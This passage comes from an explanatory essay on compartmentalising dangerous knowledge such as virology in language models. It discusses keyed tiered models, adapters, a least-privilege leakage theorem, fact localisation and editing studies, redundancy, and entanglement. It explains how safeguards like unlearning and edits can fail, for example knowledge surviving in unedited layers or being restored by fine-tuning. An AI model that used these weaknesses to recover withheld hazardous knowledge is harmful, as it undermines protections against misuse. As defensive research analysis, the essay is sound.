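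Revoking the key is harder still. An operating system can cancel a token because every use of the token goes through the system. Once the weights are public, people can use the key without going through the company. The company could publish a new model with a new key, but the old key would still work on every copy of the old model. If the company discovered that one of its approved laboratories was a bad actor, it could stop giving that laboratory new keys but could not remove the access to virology the laboratory already had.

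A LoRA adapter that the company gives only to approved users can also be copied, and is just as hard to revoke. But people without the adapter have nothing to attack, because the private training is in that file. With a Tiered Language Model, the private knowledge is in the published weights, and attackers can work on it for years without the company noticing. A hospital that stored patient records this way would be relying on nobody ever finding a better attack.

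El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding adapters limits open research and that distributing them takes more storage. In their comparison, an adapter that learned Spanish about as well took 3 megabytes for the smaller model and would take about 1.9 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. An adapter that size is much larger than a key but small compared with the model, which the user has to download anyway.

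The company could instead keep a Tiered Language Model on its own servers and apply the key only for approved users. It could then withdraw access at any time, and users would never need to see the key. But this gives up the main reason for putting the key in the weights, which was to control access to a published model.

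## Whether sensitive and ordinary knowledge can be separated at all

A compartment is useful only if the network can hold sensitive knowledge apart from everything else. Two sound results limit compartments, though less than they first appear to. One is a 2024 theorem that seems to rule out least privilege of this kind. The other is that researchers who look for the place where a trained network stores a fact often find several.

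### A theorem about shared data

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, proved the theorem for the case where people send their data to a company's model. Suppose a phone app checks a user's identity from a photograph. To protect the user's privacy, the phone could keep the photograph and send only a *representation*, a list of numbers computed from it. Earlier researchers had hoped to find representations that serve one task and reveal nothing else. They called this least privilege, where a privilege is the ability to infer one attribute of the person, such as gender.

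Call the photograph X, the label that the task needs Y, and the representation Z. The usefulness of Z is

utility = log₂ (chance of guessing Y from Z ÷ chance of guessing Y without Z)

A company that learns the label can also guess anything that correlates with it. Stadler and colleagues call this *fundamental leakage*, and no representation can prevent it. They therefore count only what Z adds. For any other attribute S,

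leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing S from Z and Y ÷ chance of guessing S from Y alone)

A representation satisfies least privilege at level γ if its leakage is at most γ for every possible attribute. According to the theorem, no such representation can have a utility above γ. A more useful representation must therefore reveal more about something other than the task, however the developers trained the network.

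The main assumption is that any photograph could have received any label. This is realistic when labels are subjective or contain mistakes. If the photograph fully determined the label, the phone could work out the label and send only that, leaking nothing else.

### An example with 100 photographs

Suppose a phone app predicts whether people would describe a face as smiling, and the phone sends only the shape of the mouth. Of 100 photographs, 50 show upturned mouths and 50 show flat ones. People label 45 of the faces with upturned mouths as smiling, and five of those with flat mouths. Age correlates with the label because 60 per cent of the people with upturned mouths are under 40, compared with 40 per cent of those with flat mouths.

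| What the company guesses | Without the mouth shape | With the mouth shape | Log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 50% | 90% | 0.85 (utility) |
| Under 40 or not, given the label | 58% | 60% | 0.05 (leakage) |
| Team of five, given the label | 10% | 20% | 1.00 (leakage) |

The label alone lets the company guess age correctly 58 per cent of the time, since 29 of the 50 people labelled as smiling are under 40. The mouth shape adds only two percentage points, so this representation hides age quite well.

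Under the theorem, some other attribute must leak by at least 0.85, and team membership can be such an attribute. Suppose the 50 people labelled as smiling form ten teams of five, nine with upturned mouths and one with flat mouths. The other 50 also form ten teams of five, nine with flat mouths and one with upturned mouths. A company that knows only a person's label has a one in ten chance of naming their team. If it also knows the mouth shape, it can name the correct team for all five people in the odd team and, on average, for five of the other 45 people with the same label. It is then right for ten people out of 50, twice as many as with the label alone.

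The proof constructs an attribute like this for any representation. It splits the commoner kinds of photograph into more groups, so that every group is equally hard to guess in advance. Anything the representation reveals about the photograph then improves the guess as much as possible. The largest possible leakage is

log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z | x)

which adds up, over each value the representation can take, the highest probability that any photograph gives it. Here there are two values, and some photograph produces each with certainty, so the result is log₂ 2 = 1. The utility can't exceed this, because the representation contains information about the label only through the photograph. Knowing the label doesn't lower the figure either, because under the assumption no label rules out any photograph.

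Nobody would need to hide these teams. They depend on both the label and the photograph, which the definition allows. In this example, no attribute of the photograph alone could improve the company's guess by more than a ninth.

### Leakage in real data

The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, possibly an artificial one. Stadler and colleagues therefore tested ordinary attributes, using 13,143 face photographs with labels such as "smiling", "male" and "pointy nose". They trained a network to predict one of 12 attributes, then trained an attacker to infer each of the others from the network's last layer. For all 12 tasks, the leakage about at least one other attribute exceeded the utility. The network that recognised smiles, for example, helped the attacker guess whether someone was white.

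They then trained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. This worked for that attribute, but in every case the leakage of another attribute exceeded the network's utility. In census data, a network trained to predict income while hiding other information still had leakage greater than its utility for two of the four attributes tested. Tests on hospital records, and on gradients that users share in place of their data, also supported the theorem.

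These experiments make the theorem more worrying for privacy, because the leaked attributes were ones people might care about. But they also show that training can hide one chosen attribute, which is closer to what most compartment designs are meant to do.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a useful representation can't keep leakage about every other attribute of its input close to the fundamental leakage. A company that wants to withhold virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics has a much narrower aim, because it doesn't need to hide the rest of what its model has learned.

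The two problems also differ in who needs protection, since Stadler and colleagues protect a user's data from the company that runs the model, while a compartment protects knowledge in the company's model from the user. The attacker in the theorem reads the network's internal numbers, which most users never see. If the virology compartment is off for a public user, it does not run, even if the representation of that user's question reveals a great deal about them.

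The theorem is more relevant to compartments if the input is the training data and the representation is the trained weights. Useful weights will then reveal something about the data they were trained on. But the theorem still allows non-interference, because a representation that ignores its input leaks nothing about it. Tiwari and colleagues' design ignores forbidden data in this way and gets its usefulness from other data.

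The theorem counts against the most literal version of least privilege, in which a model that drafts tax letters would contain only what tax letters require. Anyone who claims that a restricted model contains "nothing else" would need an unusually simple task or a weaker definition of leakage. But the theorem does not show that compartments for a few named subjects must fail. Stadler and colleagues suggest that limiting which attributes count as leakage might allow a better trade-off, and a list of sensitive subjects is one such limit.

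Hiding even one fixed attribute can reduce performance on a task, a trade-off for which Stadler and colleagues cite an earlier proof. For a compartment, the loss depends on how much the sensitive subject overlaps with the permitted ones, and on whether the network stores them in different places.

### Where a network stores a fact

Many researchers have looked for facts in the MLP layers, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites a line of studies as strong evidence that these layers store them. One common method, *causal tracing*, tests which layers carry a fact while the model answers a question. For example, a model given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" might assign "Seattle" a probability of 92 per cent. Researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability falls sharply. They then restore the original vectors a few layers at a time. If the probability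 recovers, those layers carried information about the answer.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing where a model seems to store a fact also shows where to change it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact by changing one MLP matrix. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1 percentage points. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to those layers still worked.

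Part of the reason could be that ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than about another 3 per cent of the variation.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For access control, this means a successful edit is poor evidence that the old information was removed. The model may give a new answer while the old one remains in weights that the edit did not change.

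*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem. In its tests, unlearning hardly changed the model's activations in the first two-thirds of the layers but changed them sharply after that. The unlearning had mainly changed how the model turned its knowledge into an answer.

Locating facts differently may help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares tracing outputs with searching for the layers that look up a fact, such as those that add an athlete's sport to the vector for the athlete's name. The reasoning is that an edit to the components found by tracing may leave the fact extractable in other ways.

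### More than one path to the same answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to recall a fact. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed the vectors for her name through a few chosen layers and gave vectors from a question about Bill Gates to the layers in between. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed Merkel's vectors in those layers.

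The study tested 2,000 facts in each of two models with 8 billion weights. On average, recall needed about five layers in Llama 3.1 and seven in Qwen3, and the layers were often not next to one another. In just over 80 per cent of cases, the search also found a different set of layers that could produce the same answer. For about a third of the facts, the early layers of one set could also be combined with the later layers of the other to produce the answer.

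This could explain the editing results, because an edit might succeed at any step that recall depends on, wherever the fact is stored. It also fits Rauba and colleagues' finding that many combinations of rank cuts suppress chemistry. The search for paths was not exhaustive, so there may be others. But Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use the alternative paths in normal operation.

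The findings are consistent with the view that MLP layers store facts, since a fact could be spread over several of these layers with enough duplication that no single one is essential. Virology knowledge stored this way would still be hard to find in a trained model and remove.

### When other layers compensate

A network can also respond to a missing part without further training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion weights from the Chinchilla family. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from an unrelated prompt, then measured how the score of the model's preferred answer changed.

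Disabling a layer that supported the model's preferred answer often caused a later attention layer to support that answer more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the answer's score, also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If such a layer contributed 10 points, disabling it would lower the final score by only about 3. A tester who judged the layer by that drop would greatly underestimate its contribution.

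Some networks learn to cope with missing components because their developers switch off random ones during training, a technique called dropout. The model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout. They speculate that learning might sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can recover.

Adjacent layers also counteract each other when no part of the model is disabled. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the directions of the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed the same way. They found this pattern in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

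A layer adjusts to the output of the layer before it. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output, the following layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the following layer often added something in the same direction, particularly early in the network. The following layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they have not tested this explanation.

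For a compartment, this means that switching off a component removes its own contribution and can also change what the rest of the network computes. The execution guarantee still holds, since the component does not run. But the effect of switching it off on the model's abilities is hard to predict from the component alone, so the operator has to measure it with the component off.

However, the rest of the network cannot compensate with knowledge it never learned. In these experiments, ordinary training had let every layer learn from all the text. If training keeps virology out of the core, no second copy remains when the compartment is off, and the core can compensate only with related knowledge it was allowed to learn.

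### Giving knowledge a location

Designers who build compartments during training don't have to find where a model stored its knowledge of virology, because they decide where it goes. Experiments with SGTM and GRAM show that this works at least partly, and that most of the removed knowledge is hard to restore with a small amount of fine-tuning.

*LACUNA* planted invented personal data in known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, then measured how much knowing the location helps unlearning. It scored each unlearning method by how well its changes picked out the weights that held the data, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method given the location scored 0.915.

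The models treated with the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses after fine-tuning on other people's details, but an existing method resisted this attack equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers. Planted data also have a definite location, which knowledge from ordinary pretraining may lack.

Further training may also change where knowledge is stored in a network. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a map of a network's components made before such training, which is another reason to test whether GRAM's separation survives instruction tuning.

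### Reducing entanglement

*Entanglement* is overlap between sensitive and ordinary knowledge that prevents removing one without harming the other. Many researchers had assumed that it makes unlearning harder, but earlier experiments varied only the data or the unlearning method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the model itself.

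The researchers trained six models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training, with biology as the forget data. More SGTM made the models' activations on biology more distinct from those on other text. They left the compartment in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods that had no information about where the biology was.

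They then compared the models at the same level of forgetting, an increase of 0.4 in the loss on biology. With two methods, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage on other subjects as the most entangled one. With the third, the damage was 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. SGTM may have changed other properties of the models too, so entanglement might not explain the whole effect. The comparison also measured prediction error straight after unlearning, and fine-tuning often restores knowledge that RMU, one of the three methods, seems to remove.

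Still, this is the best evidence that entanglement is partly a product of training and that developers can reduce it. The subjects closest to biology (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) were harder to protect, separating from it only about two-thirds as much as unrelated subjects did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles in these fields contain unlabelled biology. Better labels could reduce that part of the overlap, but some would remain because work in these fields uses biology.

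### Skills that serve both purposes

A chemist developing a painkiller has to plan reactions, predict by-products and purify the result. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs the same skills. Even if a model's developer could choose where in the network to put each piece of knowledge, they would still have to decide where to put general chemistry.

Legitimate users and attackers sometimes need the same chemistry. Putting that knowledge in the model's core makes it available to everyone, including attackers, while putting it in a restricted compartment keeps it from students and industrial chemists until they get permission. Storing a copy in each place doesn't help, because attackers can use the public one. Training can reduce accidental overlap between two subjects in the weights, but it can't remove the chemistry that both uses require.

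A compartment can be useful even if it withholds only a small part of the knowledge a harmful project needs, as long as that part is essential and hard to replace. Suppose a project has ten steps, eight of which are ordinary chemistry, and the compartment covers only the other two. An attacker can still get help with the eight, but the project fails if the other two are hard and the attacker can't learn them elsewhere. The compartment adds little if those two steps are easy to find online or a capable core can work them out.

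Fundamental leakage is a useful comparison, though the theorem does not cover this case. Just as anyone who receives the label can infer whatever follows from it, anyone with access to general chemistry knowledge can use it for whatever chemistry makes possible. A finer boundary can't prevent this without also removing some of the permitted chemistry.

Restricting access to private records rarely harms legitimate users, because no other patient's treatment depends on the model having memorised one person's biopsy result. Restricting a narrow technical subject would harm more of them, though fewer than restricting general chemistry. To decide where the subject's boundary should go, a company has to estimate how many legitimate users would lose help and how much an attacker would gain. Those estimates depend on what work people do and what they can find elsewhere, so the company can't get them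 from the network's weights.
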